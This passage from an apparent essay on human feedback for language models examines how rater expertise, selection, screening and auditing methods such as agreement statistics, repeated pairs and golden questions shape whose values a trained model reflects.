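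The problem extends beyond Google's contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. AWU-CWA is a union that campaigns for these workers, so respondents may be unusually dissatisfied. They also do many kinds of data work, and a person can lack training for a task even in their own field.

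### What specialists notice

Specialists seem to find errors that simpler checks miss. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests reward models that judge answers about images. For questions in 30 college subjects and in mathematics, the researchers had models reason step by step, then compared the final answers with a key. The vendor Surge AI recruited specialists at $250 an hour to read the reasoning behind the answers that matched. The researchers discarded 40% of these samples because the specialists found flaws in the reasoning.

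A program that checked only the final answer would have accepted all of these flawed arguments. Training a model on that program's judgments would reward bad arguments that reached the right answer. Knowledge of the subject probably helped the specialists find the flaws, though patience may have helped too. No general raters read the same samples, so nobody knows how many of the flaws an attentive non-specialist would have caught.

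Three specialists judged whether each answer was correct, and in the pilot stage they were unanimous on 61% of answers. After Yasunaga and colleagues revised the instructions, unanimity rose to 75%. To compare these figures with other studies, we can convert them to agreement between two people. When three people split on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one of the three possible pairs agrees, so two randomly chosen raters agreed on 74% of answers before the revision (61% plus a third of 39%) and 83% after it.

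The new instructions told raters to look for omissions as well as errors, and to count only major ones. During the pilot, some had objected to an answer because they couldn't tell from a photograph whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. So part of the disagreement had been about what the job required rather than about the answers. But telling raters to ignore small problems can raise agreement without making them more accurate, because it leaves them less to disagree about. The figures also include raters who judged image captions and other general material, and the paper doesn't give separate results for each subject.

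A more direct test would compare specialists rating inside their own field with specialists rating outside it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried this with data from HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers that physicians helped grade. They found that rating a case in one's own specialty had no detectable effect on disagreement. But the data didn't record the physicians' specialties, so the researchers guessed them from the cases each physician had graded. On average, the guessed specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases. They call the test underpowered, and it could easily have missed a real benefit. More agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better ratings, since two outsiders can share the same misconception.

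To find out what specialists add, researchers would need to give specialists and general raters the same pairs of responses, with equal pay and time, and score factual accuracy separately from overall preference. If the groups disagreed about a drug dose, the specialists would probably be right, but if they disagreed about whether a chatbot should urge a patient to try dialysis, the experiment wouldn't show which group to follow.

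### Estimating expertise from the ratings

A company could also ignore what raters claim about themselves and estimate their reliability from their work. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this while training a language model, using only the labels and a record of who gave each one. They assume that a rater either gives the answer the model would give or guesses:

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ chooses } y) = \rho_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{K}$$

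Here K is the number of possible labels and ρᵢ (rho) is the rater's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for fully reliable. This formula resembles the model in which careless raters flip coins. Training adjusts the language model and every rater's ρ together. Raters whose labels fit the pattern that emerges get a higher ρ, and their later labels count for more.

The formula implies how much more. Each label moves the model in proportion to the estimated chance that it was a real judgement and not a guess:

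$$\text{weight} = \frac{\rho_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y)}{\rho_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + (1-\rho_i)/K}$$

Suppose there are two possible labels and the model currently gives one of them a probability of 80%.

| Rater's estimated reliability | Weight if she gives the likely label | Weight if she gives the unlikely label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 94% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 9% |

The method can also estimate a separate ρ for each subject, so in principle a company could find that a physicist is reliable on physics but unreliable on medicine without checking credentials. It works even when each item has only one label, which is common in commercial data.

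Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on three sets of labels from crowd workers whose reliability varied widely. In one, more than 4,000 people had marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and their agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. The method beat the best alternative, such as a majority vote, in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had kept only the most and least reliable workers, which favors the method because reliability would differ less in an ordinary workforce.

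They also simulated raters on multiple-choice questions, and the method beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. But the unreliable raters in these simulations gave the right answer only 10% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. Real raters who don't know the subject are unlikely to do so much worse than chance.

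The method suits questions with a right answer. Ghiasvand and colleagues aim to recover a reference answer, not to represent the range of views among raters, and they tested classification and multiple-choice labels, not preferences. Applied to the dialysis answers, the method would treat a rater who consistently favoured the less popular one as a guesser and give her votes less weight. Like a consistency filter, it could also reward a shortcut that most raters share and mark down the few who checked the facts. In every simulation, at least one rater in three was 90% reliable, but a workforce that shares a shortcut may have no raters that reliable.

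### When specialists disagree

Checking a rater against other specialists works only if those specialists mostly agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion, such as asking for missing information. Nearly every case had judgements from two physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Agreement on 77.5% sounds respectable until you allow for chance. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two people who said so at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians got roughly 36% of the way from there to perfect agreement. (This is a rough calculation, since some criteria were easier to meet than others.)

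A few harsh or lenient physicians accounted for little of the disagreement. Differences in leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to individual cases and treat it as noise in the physicians' judgement.

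The 81.8% figure overstates the noise because the statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the figure also includes differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognized. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which implies a variance between them of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement between physicians judging the same case therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation, and more than a quarter of what was counted as noise reflects agreement.

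Their most useful finding concerns the questions themselves. A separate group of physicians had marked whether each question was uncertain, and why.

| Kind of question | Cases on which physicians split |
| --- | --- |
| No marked uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Uncertain only because medicine has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently agree fairly well on how to answer when medical knowledge is uncertain. They disagree when the question leaves out something important, perhaps because each imagines a different patient. If the dialysis message doesn't say how ill the woman is, one physician may picture someone who could gain years of life and another someone close to death. A company could reduce this disagreement by supplying more detail, without anyone having to give up an honest opinion. But the marks explained only about 3% of the variation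 in disagreement, so most of it would remain.

Medicine had this problem long before chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, but only 48% for borderline abnormal cells. When pathologists saw the same borderline slides again, they repeated their diagnosis in 53% of cases. A specialist who disagrees with a colleague about a case might also disagree with her own diagnosis if she saw the case on another day.

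Business experts appear to change their minds too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked people to rescore some business proposals about three months after first scoring them. Of the scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The paper doesn't say how many scores this covers, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. No score moved by more than one point, so this is fairly weak evidence that expert judgement is unstable.

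A company still has to turn disagreement into a label. At GlobalLogic, according to a worker in the article that Casilli reposted, raters whose scores differed would meet, and in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their score. Casilli told the Guardian that people with more cultural capital may sway the group. That would be a particular risk when one of the two raters is a doctor. Her colleague should probably defer to her about how kidneys fail, but may then also defer to her on moral questions, such as whether an old woman is being selfish.

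### From comparing answers to writing rubrics

Specialists' time is scarce, and each comparison covers only one pair of answers. If they instead write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, a cheaper rater or an AI judge can apply it to any number of answers. A physician who takes five minutes to compare two answers to a question would need 83 hours to compare 1,000 pairs, but she might write a rubric for that question in twenty minutes.

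A rubric can also separate qualities that a preference label combines. A rater who has to answer "Does it describe what happens without dialysis?" can't simply pick the friendlier response. HealthBench scores responses on criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides whether the response meets each one. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, the AI grader HealthBench used, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

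But someone has to choose the criteria and the points. Here are two rubrics for the dialysis question:

| Criterion | Which answer meets it | Points if the author stresses choice | Points if the author stresses survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describes what to expect without dialysis | Accepting | 5 | 5 |
| Respects the decision she has made | Accepting | 8 | 2 |
| Suggests trying dialysis for a short time | Urging | 3 | 9 |
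| Total for the accepting answer | | 13 | 7 |
| Total for the urging answer | | 3 | 9 |

A physician could endorse every criterion here without deciding which answer is better, because that depends on the points assigned to each, and medical knowledge doesn't determine those. It also doesn't determine what the author leaves out. Neither rubric mentions the daughter, so a model trained on either would lose no points by ignoring her. The author also has to decide what satisfies each criterion, such as whether an answer that asks the woman if she is sure still respects her decision. Because the points are added together, a disrespectful answer can make up the lost points by being informative.

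Many of HealthBench's criteria involve judgements of this sort. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify 74 criteria, and at least two of the three labelled about 70% of them normative rather than factual or procedural. The models agreed only moderately, and "normative" can cover good communication as well as ethics. Still, a rubric written by a medical specialist contains more than medical facts.

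Rubrics make these choices easier to see than comparisons do, since a critic can read the points and object to them. They also leave the choices to fewer people. One person's unusual view has little effect when a hundred raters compare answers, but a specialist who writes a rubric alone applies her view to every answer scored with it. Her errors then become systematic bias instead of random error spread among many raters, and careful grading doesn't prevent this.

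Written rules may also leave out part of what a specialist knows. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The best of four methods reproduced between 23% and 46% of each expert's scores. One method edited the model using a description of the expert's background. Adding the criteria that the expert claimed to use worsened the match for seven experts, by up to 13 points, left it unchanged for one and improved it for one.

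The researchers suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't fully put into words. The researchers also point out that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalizing. Another explanation is that an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 isn't good at turning written criteria into scores, and a stronger model might follow the same descriptions much better.

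Lin and colleagues' claim that values are especially hard to imitate is less convincing. The edited model matched about a third of the scores for technical validity, specificity and market size, but under 10% for competitive advantage, need and innovativeness. They say the harder qualities depend on outside knowledge or value judgements, but they had earlier put market size in that category too. The match for innovativeness was 4%, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 25 points. The model was probably giving scores in the wrong range, so the low match reflects a problem with the model more than the difficulty of judging innovativeness.

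If specialists' ratings do conflict with the rubrics they write, it isn't obvious which a company should prefer. A physician might write that a patient's decision deserves respect, then keep choosing answers that urge treatment. Her rubric may be an idealized account of how she judges, or it may be her considered view, which she forgets when she reads quickly.

### Whether anyone is an expert on values

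Some people seem to think better about moral questions than others. They know more of the relevant facts, notice who else is affected and catch themselves being inconsistent. People can practise these abilities. A palliative care doctor may have talked with hundreds of families about stopping treatment, and a medical ethicist will have considered whether a patient under pressure from her family is choosing freely. Most raters have never thought about these questions and may make up a preference on the spot. If a company wants ratings that reflect good judgement, it has some reason to choose people who have had practice.

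The company would have trouble recognizing moral experts. It can test a physician's knowledge of doses against a reference book, but there is no such book for judging whether someone is being selfish. If the company tests moral experts by whether they reach the conclusion it expects, it is selecting people who agree with it. It could instead test their reasoning, by checking that they treat similar cases alike and can state the opposing view fairly. That would screen out some bad judges, but a hospital chaplain and a secular ethicist might both pass and still prefer different answers. The company would then settle the question by choosing which of them to hire.

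Expert pathologists disagree with each other, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is no expertise. But pathologists can often find out later who was right from how the disease develops. No later event shows whether the woman should have tried dialysis, because she might live another two years and resent it.

Knowing best also does not give someone the right to decide. Even if the ethicist's moral judgement were better than the patient's, the patient would still have the right to refuse treatment. How much this matters depends on which of Coyne's three jobs the raters have. An ethicist's view could deserve extra weight if the raters are providing evidence about a moral truth, but not if they are voting. If they are applying a company's policy, the best person for the job may be neither a doctor nor an ethicist.

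Moral experience seems most useful where people already share the value in question. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't frighten a patient into treatment with a misleading prognosis. A palliative care doctor is better than most people at spotting a sentence that does this, because she knows the prognosis and how such sentences affect people. Her experience gives her much less claim to decide how to weigh a daughter's grief against her mother's wish to stop treatment.

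If a company followed Coyne's advice to collect such judgements separately, the physician could check the medical claims and point out what the answers missed, while other people decided how hard the chatbot should push.

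## How the choice of raters decides whose values count

Companies seldom hire raters for their values, but the pool still depends on who accepts the pay offered, who passes the screening, and who stays after performance reviews. Each of these filters can change which answers raters prefer, even if every rater reads the answers carefully and rates them honestly.

### Who takes the work

People take rating work when it is better than their other options. An advertisement offering $15 an hour might attract students in Ohio and experienced teachers in Manila. If the company raises the rate or accepts applicants from only one country, different people apply, and they may hold different opinions.

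Online pieceworkers often differ from the public. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) surveyed about 600 US workers on Mechanical Turk, of whom 47% leaned Democratic, 22.5% leaned Republican, and 61% had a four-year degree. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 US workers whom Anthropic paid to provoke bad answers from its models. Two-thirds had a degree, compared with a third of the population, but the share who were White (79%) was close to the census figure (76%). Neither study varied the pay, so the skew could come from the platform or from who is comfortable working online.

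A company can correct part of this by recruiting raters to match a census, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM's UK and US samples. They also linked each rating to a detailed profile of the rater, so that researchers could compare groups on controversial topics. But matching a census on traits like age and sex doesn't ensure that raters' preferences, such as how they feel about blunt advice, are representative. A 60-year-old who signs up for paid online studies may view chatbots differently from one who would never consider it.

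### Who passes the screening

According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), companies commonly screen raters on how well they agree with each other and with experts, and keep those who agree closely with the experts. This removes careless raters but can also remove careful ones who hold a different view.

Suppose 100 careful applicants each judge 20 test pairs. In 12 pairs, one answer contains an obvious mistake, and everyone rejects that answer. In the other eight, as in the unhappy husband's question, one answer is blunt and the other is gentle. Seventy applicants always prefer the blunt answer, and 30 always prefer the gentle one. The company keeps anyone who agrees with its researchers on at least 75% of the pairs.

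| | All applicants | Kept if researchers prefer blunt answers | Kept if researchers prefer gentle answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Agreement between two random raters | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Votes for the gentle answer on the eight pairs | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Applicants who disagree with the researchers match them on 12 of 20 pairs (60%), so they all fail. Agreement rises to 100% in both cases, so a buyer who saw only that figure couldn't tell which group the company had turned away.

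The filter does the most harm when the researchers hold the minority view, because the model then learns the minority's preference instead of the majority's. When the researchers side with the majority, the filter's effect depends on how strongly the company trains. With β at 0.1, a 70–30 split already produces a model that is nearly always blunt, so removing the minority changes little. With β at 1, a model that began with an even mix of blunt and gentle answers would give the gentle answer 30% of the time without screening, and almost never with it.

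If the company only wanted raters to apply its researchers' judgement, none of this is a distortion.

### Who stays, and who does most of the work

Some companies repeat the test on people they have already hired. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers evaluate raters and select those who perform well, for example those with high agreement, as "super raters". GlobalLogic uses the same title for its better-paid staff. A rater with unusual views who barely passed the first test can still lose her place in the second.

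The raters who stay don't all have equal influence. By the time Anthropic's researchers chose which raters to keep for an early assistant, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, which is enough for one person's taste to matter. The company found that workers on Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task, produced data much faster than those on Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour. Per-task pay can therefore give fast workers more influence over the model's values, whether or not they are careless.

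### Two choices from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes how OpenAI chose its raters, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic chose its own.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | US workers on Mechanical Turk, with some from Upwork |
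| Main test | Agreement with researchers on which text was sensitive and which answers were better | Spot-checks of how well and how variedly they wrote |
| Pass mark | About 75% agreement, applied loosely | None stated |
| Agreement reported | 72.6% between screened raters | About 63% between workers and researchers |

OpenAI also scored applicants' own replies to sensitive prompts, looking for about 6 out of 7, and asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot offence. It wanted a team that could do this for many kinds of people, but said it couldn't legally hire by demographic group.

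Nineteen of OpenAI's raters answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Half were men, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. More than half chose "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity, but the list had no South Asian option, so some of them were probably Bangladeshi. Two years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had described its raters as more likely to be White and American. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no comparable information about raters for GPT-4 or later work.

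Unlike in the example above, the screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without testing them, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The two groups may have judged different material, or people who are good at noticing subtle offence may have more to disagree about.

The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. OpenAI took this as evidence that InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the screened raters' tastes. But the comparison is a weak test of values, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and people who disagree about divorce, for example, can still agree that an answer ignored the question.

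In a further test, OpenAI's researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data they had seen. The small gap suggests that most of what the models learned applied to other raters too. If all five groups had passed the same screening, though, the result provides little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people who failed it.

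Anthropic's team screened workers by their writing, which was easier to check than their ratings. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges. They banned a few workers for very poor data but nobody for disagreeing. Selecting for writing still probably favoured educated, fluent writers of English. The team had also tried workers outside the US and found their data considerably worse, but they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

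Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. Some of the disagreement was probably individual error rather than a difference in values, because the largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. A reward model averages out such errors, but it would still learn a preference that the workers shared. The comparison used about 320 examples, which Anthropic suspected were unrepresentative.

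### What changes when the pool changes

Neither company trained a second model on a different pool to test the effect of its choice. Ali, Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific and showed each five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a small model without safety training, so many were unpleasant. Participants rated every answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

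Ali and colleagues then took two contrasting groups, such as men and women, and fine-tuned a separate model on an equal number of ratings from each. They repeated this with seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Groups compared | Difference in their ratings | Difference between models trained on their ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Men's model was 3.5 points more toxic |
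| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Conservatives' model was 4.9 points less emotionally aware |
| Black and White participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | Black participants' model was 4.6 points less emotionally aware |

(The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the paper's figure for sensitivity.) The percentages in the middle column come from a statistical model of ordered answers, so they probably describe odds, and the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of liberals would rate an answer at least 4 for emotional awareness, 27% higher odds means about 56% of conservatives would. If half of women would give an answer at least a certain toxicity rating, about 45% of men would.

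People aged 51–60 found the answers 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did. The main results show no difference between Americans and Germans.

The differences between the trained models were modest but consistent and statistically reliable. They are good evidence for the third premise, that training picks up a lean the raters share, when that lean comes from who the raters are. The effects were also narrow, since a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more or less emotionally aware than one trained on men's.

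Groups who gave higher scores for emotional awareness produced models with less of it. This may be because raters who are satisfied with most answers give feedback that changes them less in training. It could also be because GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and White participants. Ali and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but those experts also have a view of what emotional awareness is. GPT-4o-mini's scores therefore show that the models differ, but are weaker evidence that one is better. It would help to have each group rate the models trained on the other group's feedback.

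A company also learns little about an individual rater from the groups they belong to. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters within each group agreed on toxicity, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Women disagreed with each other a great deal, as did conservatives.

If the models' scores shift in proportion to the mix of raters, replacing a quarter of a liberal pool with conservatives would lower the emotional awareness score by only about one point. A pay rise that changed who applied would probably change these measures by that much or less. On questions that divide the groups more sharply, such as abortion, the effect could be much larger.

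How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every toxicity rating reduced the models' toxicity by 0.242, which is 24.2 points on the scale in the table. Training on each answer's average rating reduced it by 0.229, and training on the majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039. The last result may partly reflect a lack of data, since raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. But averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, and majority voting still reduced toxicity less, so discarding minority ratings probably also weakened the training. With about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, many answers have no clear majority, and the comparison may depend on how the researchers handled those.

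### Would a wider pool correct the ratings?

In its 2020 paper, OpenAI argued that when people might disagree about how a model should behave, the raters should include members of the groups it will affect. Ali and colleagues' results support the idea that leaving a group out changes the model. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) give another reason to seek more than one opinion in *Beyond the Binary*. They had three people estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many of ten users would prefer each answer. A popular reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the question had a single correct answer, but 0.57 when several answers could be right. Part of the gap arose because more of the questions with several possible answers came from unfamiliar datasets. Without those datasets, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The test was also small, and it relied on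 three people's guesses about users rather than a poll of users.

Coyne separates diversity from representation, which people often confuse. A diverse pool of raters contains many kinds of people, while a representative pool contains them in the same proportions as the population. A company that wants to find out how its model could hurt people needs diversity, because someone who has been the target of a slur may recognize one that others miss. If it wants to know what the public thinks, it needs representation. If raters are only meant to apply the designers' judgement, Coyne considers worries about the pool misplaced and would even expect it to resemble the designers.

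One objection is that written instructions matter more than who the raters are. InstructGPT offers some support for this. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and the model usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI also suspected that its instruction to reward humility about what one knows had made the model hedge too much. It did not test either explanation by training a model under different instructions.

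Other evidence suggests that instructions have limits. OpenAI's screened raters shared detailed guidelines and a chat room where researchers answered questions, but they still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers containing links that didn't work, though Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same definitions of toxicity and emotional awareness, and the groups still differed. More specific instructions might have narrowed the gap, because a definition of toxicity leaves more to the rater's judgment than a rule such as "reject any answer that contains a slur".

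To measure this, researchers could take two groups that are known to differ, give half of each group a detailed policy and ask the other half for their own views. If the policy closed most of the gap between the groups, a company that writes detailed rules would have reason to worry less about who applies them and more about who writes them.

Another objection is that safety rules shouldn't depend on majority opinion. A chatbot shouldn't help someone override a nuclear reactor's safety systems just because most raters see no harm in it, and rules against abuse often protect small groups that a representative pool would outvote. The objection seems right for clear dangers. Widening the pool also doesn't automatically make a model safer. Ali and colleagues write that inclusive approaches improve safety, but their evidence for this comes mainly from keeping raters' disagreements in the data.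 By their own measure, a developer who cared only about low toxicity would do better to hire only women than equal numbers of women and men.

The objection is weaker for the many questions that involve no clear danger, such as whether to tell a man bluntly that his marriage is over. It also doesn't show that a company's staff should decide instead. OpenAI's researchers said they were not claiming that they, their raters or their customers were the right source of preferences. They suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text would particularly affect that group. In jury learning, which Coyne describes, a system learns to predict each rater's judgements. Its designers must then choose openly which groups should decide and in what proportions, though this choice is no easier to make.

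Coyne also describes a version of constitutional AI in which a representative group of outsiders writes the principles and a model applies them. A company could also use paid raters to apply those principles. Screening the raters for agreement would then make sense, because the standard they had to match would have come from the public.

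## How raters' work is checked

A company has to check whether its raters follow its instructions. It seldom has an answer key for the pairs they judge, so it looks for indirect signs of care. It can compare raters' choices with those of other raters, with a reviewer's or with their own earlier ones. It can also mix in questions with known answers and watch raters' screens. All of these methods catch some careless raters, but the argument's fourth premise depends on whether they would also catch a habit that most raters share.

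### Calibration and agreement

In a calibration session, new raters judge the same practice pairs, compare their choices with reference answers, and discuss the differences with a trainer. The trainer can correct misunderstandings the same day. For example, half the group might reject the critical café answer because they think the guidelines forbid bad news. But raters know the trainer is watching, so their choices are weak evidence of how they will work a month later. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unpaid training time among the problems of US data workers, and unpaid trainees have a reason to hurry.

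Calibration goes out of date when the rules change. In the Guardian investigation that Casilli reposted, one GlobalLogic worker said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Another said Google's model could not use racial slurs until February 2025, when it was allowed to repeat slurs the user had written. Google said its hate speech policies hadn't changed. A careful rater still following the old rule would reject answers that the new one allowed, and a reviewer might think she was careless.

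Once paid work begins, a company can give some pairs to two or more raters and count how often they match. Researchers usually correct the match rate for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Cohen's kappa takes the share of pairs on which two raters agree and adjusts it for the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

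A low score is hard to interpret because carelessness, vague instructions and honest disagreement all reduce it. Suppose the raters judge many pairs like the café one, where 40% of careful raters prefer the encouraging answer, and the software shows the answers in random order. Two careful raters would agree on 52% of these pairs, which gives a kappa of only 0.04.

A high score can also be misleading. Suppose both raters are careful on only 30% of pairs and otherwise pick the longer answer, which is always the encouraging one. They now agree on 70% of pairs, and kappa rises to 0.41. Measuring agreement can catch one rater who guesses while the others read, but, like peer prediction, it rewards raters who all take the same shortcut.

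### How many ratings an audit needs

In an audit, a senior rater judges a sample of another rater's pairs again, and the company counts how often their choices match. Liu and colleagues describe this as the industry's usual method and work out how well it measures η, the share of pairs a rater judges carefully. They assume, as before, that the rater chooses at random on the rest.

For one pair, let p be the probability that a careful rater picks the first answer and p_e the probability that the auditor does. Then define

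$$c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This number is close to 1 when both would almost always pick the same answer, and 0 when either is evenly split. Its average over all the pairs is c̄, which measures how strongly the tastes of careful raters and the auditor coincide. The rater matches the auditor with probability

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

If the auditor, like everyone else, has a 40% chance of preferring encouragement on the café pair, c is 0.04, and even a rater who checks every sum will match the auditor only 52% of the time.

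When the rater and the auditor lean in opposite directions, c is negative and judging carefully lowers the rater's score. Suppose she would choose the blunt answer about the unhappy marriage 70% of the time, but the auditor would choose it 30% of the time. She would match the auditor on 42% of such pairs by judging them carefully and on 50% by tossing a coin.

Suppose the company wants to tell a rater who is careful on every pair from one who is careful on 80%, with a 5% risk of error each way. If their match rates are a₁ and a₀, a standard approximation for the number of ratings it has to check is

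$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)} + \sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}\right)}{a_1 - a_0}\right)^2$$

With c̄ = 0.2, the match rates are 60% and 58%, and the auditor has to check about 6,500 ratings. A rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week would need more than six weeks to produce that many.

Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons for its early assistant, so a c̄ of 0.2 may be realistic. If those workers were careful throughout, c̄ was 0.26, and the same test would take about 3,800 ratings.

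Liu and colleagues also calculate the fewest ratings any audit could need. They assume the auditor knows what share of people would prefer each answer, and they estimate those shares with reward models. This auditor learns more from each rating, because a wrong choice is stronger evidence of guessing when people largely agree on the better answer than when they are split. Even so, on three of four public datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), the auditor needs roughly 100 to 500 ratings per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, requires far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

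A weekly audit would cover a few hundred of each rater's 1,000 ratings. Liu and colleagues call this infeasible, since a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the rating themselves. The company could instead spread each audit over several months, but by then it might have trained a model on the ratings.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose showing a rater some of the same pairs again and counting how often she repeats her choice. Even a careful rater won't always do so. They write δ for the share of carefully judged pairs on which her second choice is effectively a coin toss, so she contradicts herself on half of that share. She matches her earlier choice with probability

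$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater makes the same choice both times on 95% of repeated pairs, and a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs does so on 86%. The company can tell the two raters apart with about 110 repeated pairs, without an auditor.

| Check | Match rate if careful on every pair | Match rate if careful on 80% | Ratings to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
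| Audit, c̄ = 0.2 | 60% | 58% | About 6,500 |
| Audit, c̄ = 0.64 | 82% | 76% | About 440 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.4 | 80% | 74% | About 530 |

(A c̄ of 0.64 would mean that careful raters and the auditor each pick the same answer 90% of the time on every pair.)

Checking raters with repeated pairs is also fair to those with unusual tastes. A rater who values candour more than her colleagues do can pass by valuing it both times.

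The advantage of repeated pairs over an audit depends on δ, which probably varies with the material. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, raters' choices matched their own scores only 60% of the time. If careful raters repeated their choices at that rate, δ would be 0.8 and repeated pairs would be no more informative than an audit with c̄ = 0.2. The study compared two rating formats and allowed ties, so people probably contradict themselves less often on identical questions. But a rater with no real preference between two greetings will fail this check however carefully she reads, and a rater who remembers the pair can pass without reading it again.

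### Questions with known answers

Golden questions can catch a rater who guesses. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* requires their answers to be certain, because a wrong choice on an evenly split question doesn't show whether the rater was careless. The questions must also look like the others, or raters will save their effort for the tests. The paper recommends using at least a few tens of golden questions, since raters may find ways around a small set.

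To find suitable pairs, the researchers pick those for which a reward model predicts the winner with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's predictions for the top tenth of pairs by confidence matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time.

In the Prolific experiment from *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 90 raters each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, which have known correct answers. For 45 raters, these looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an explicit attention check, such as an instruction to select Response 2. Raters apparently earned £1, plus 50p if they got both golden questions right.

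| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

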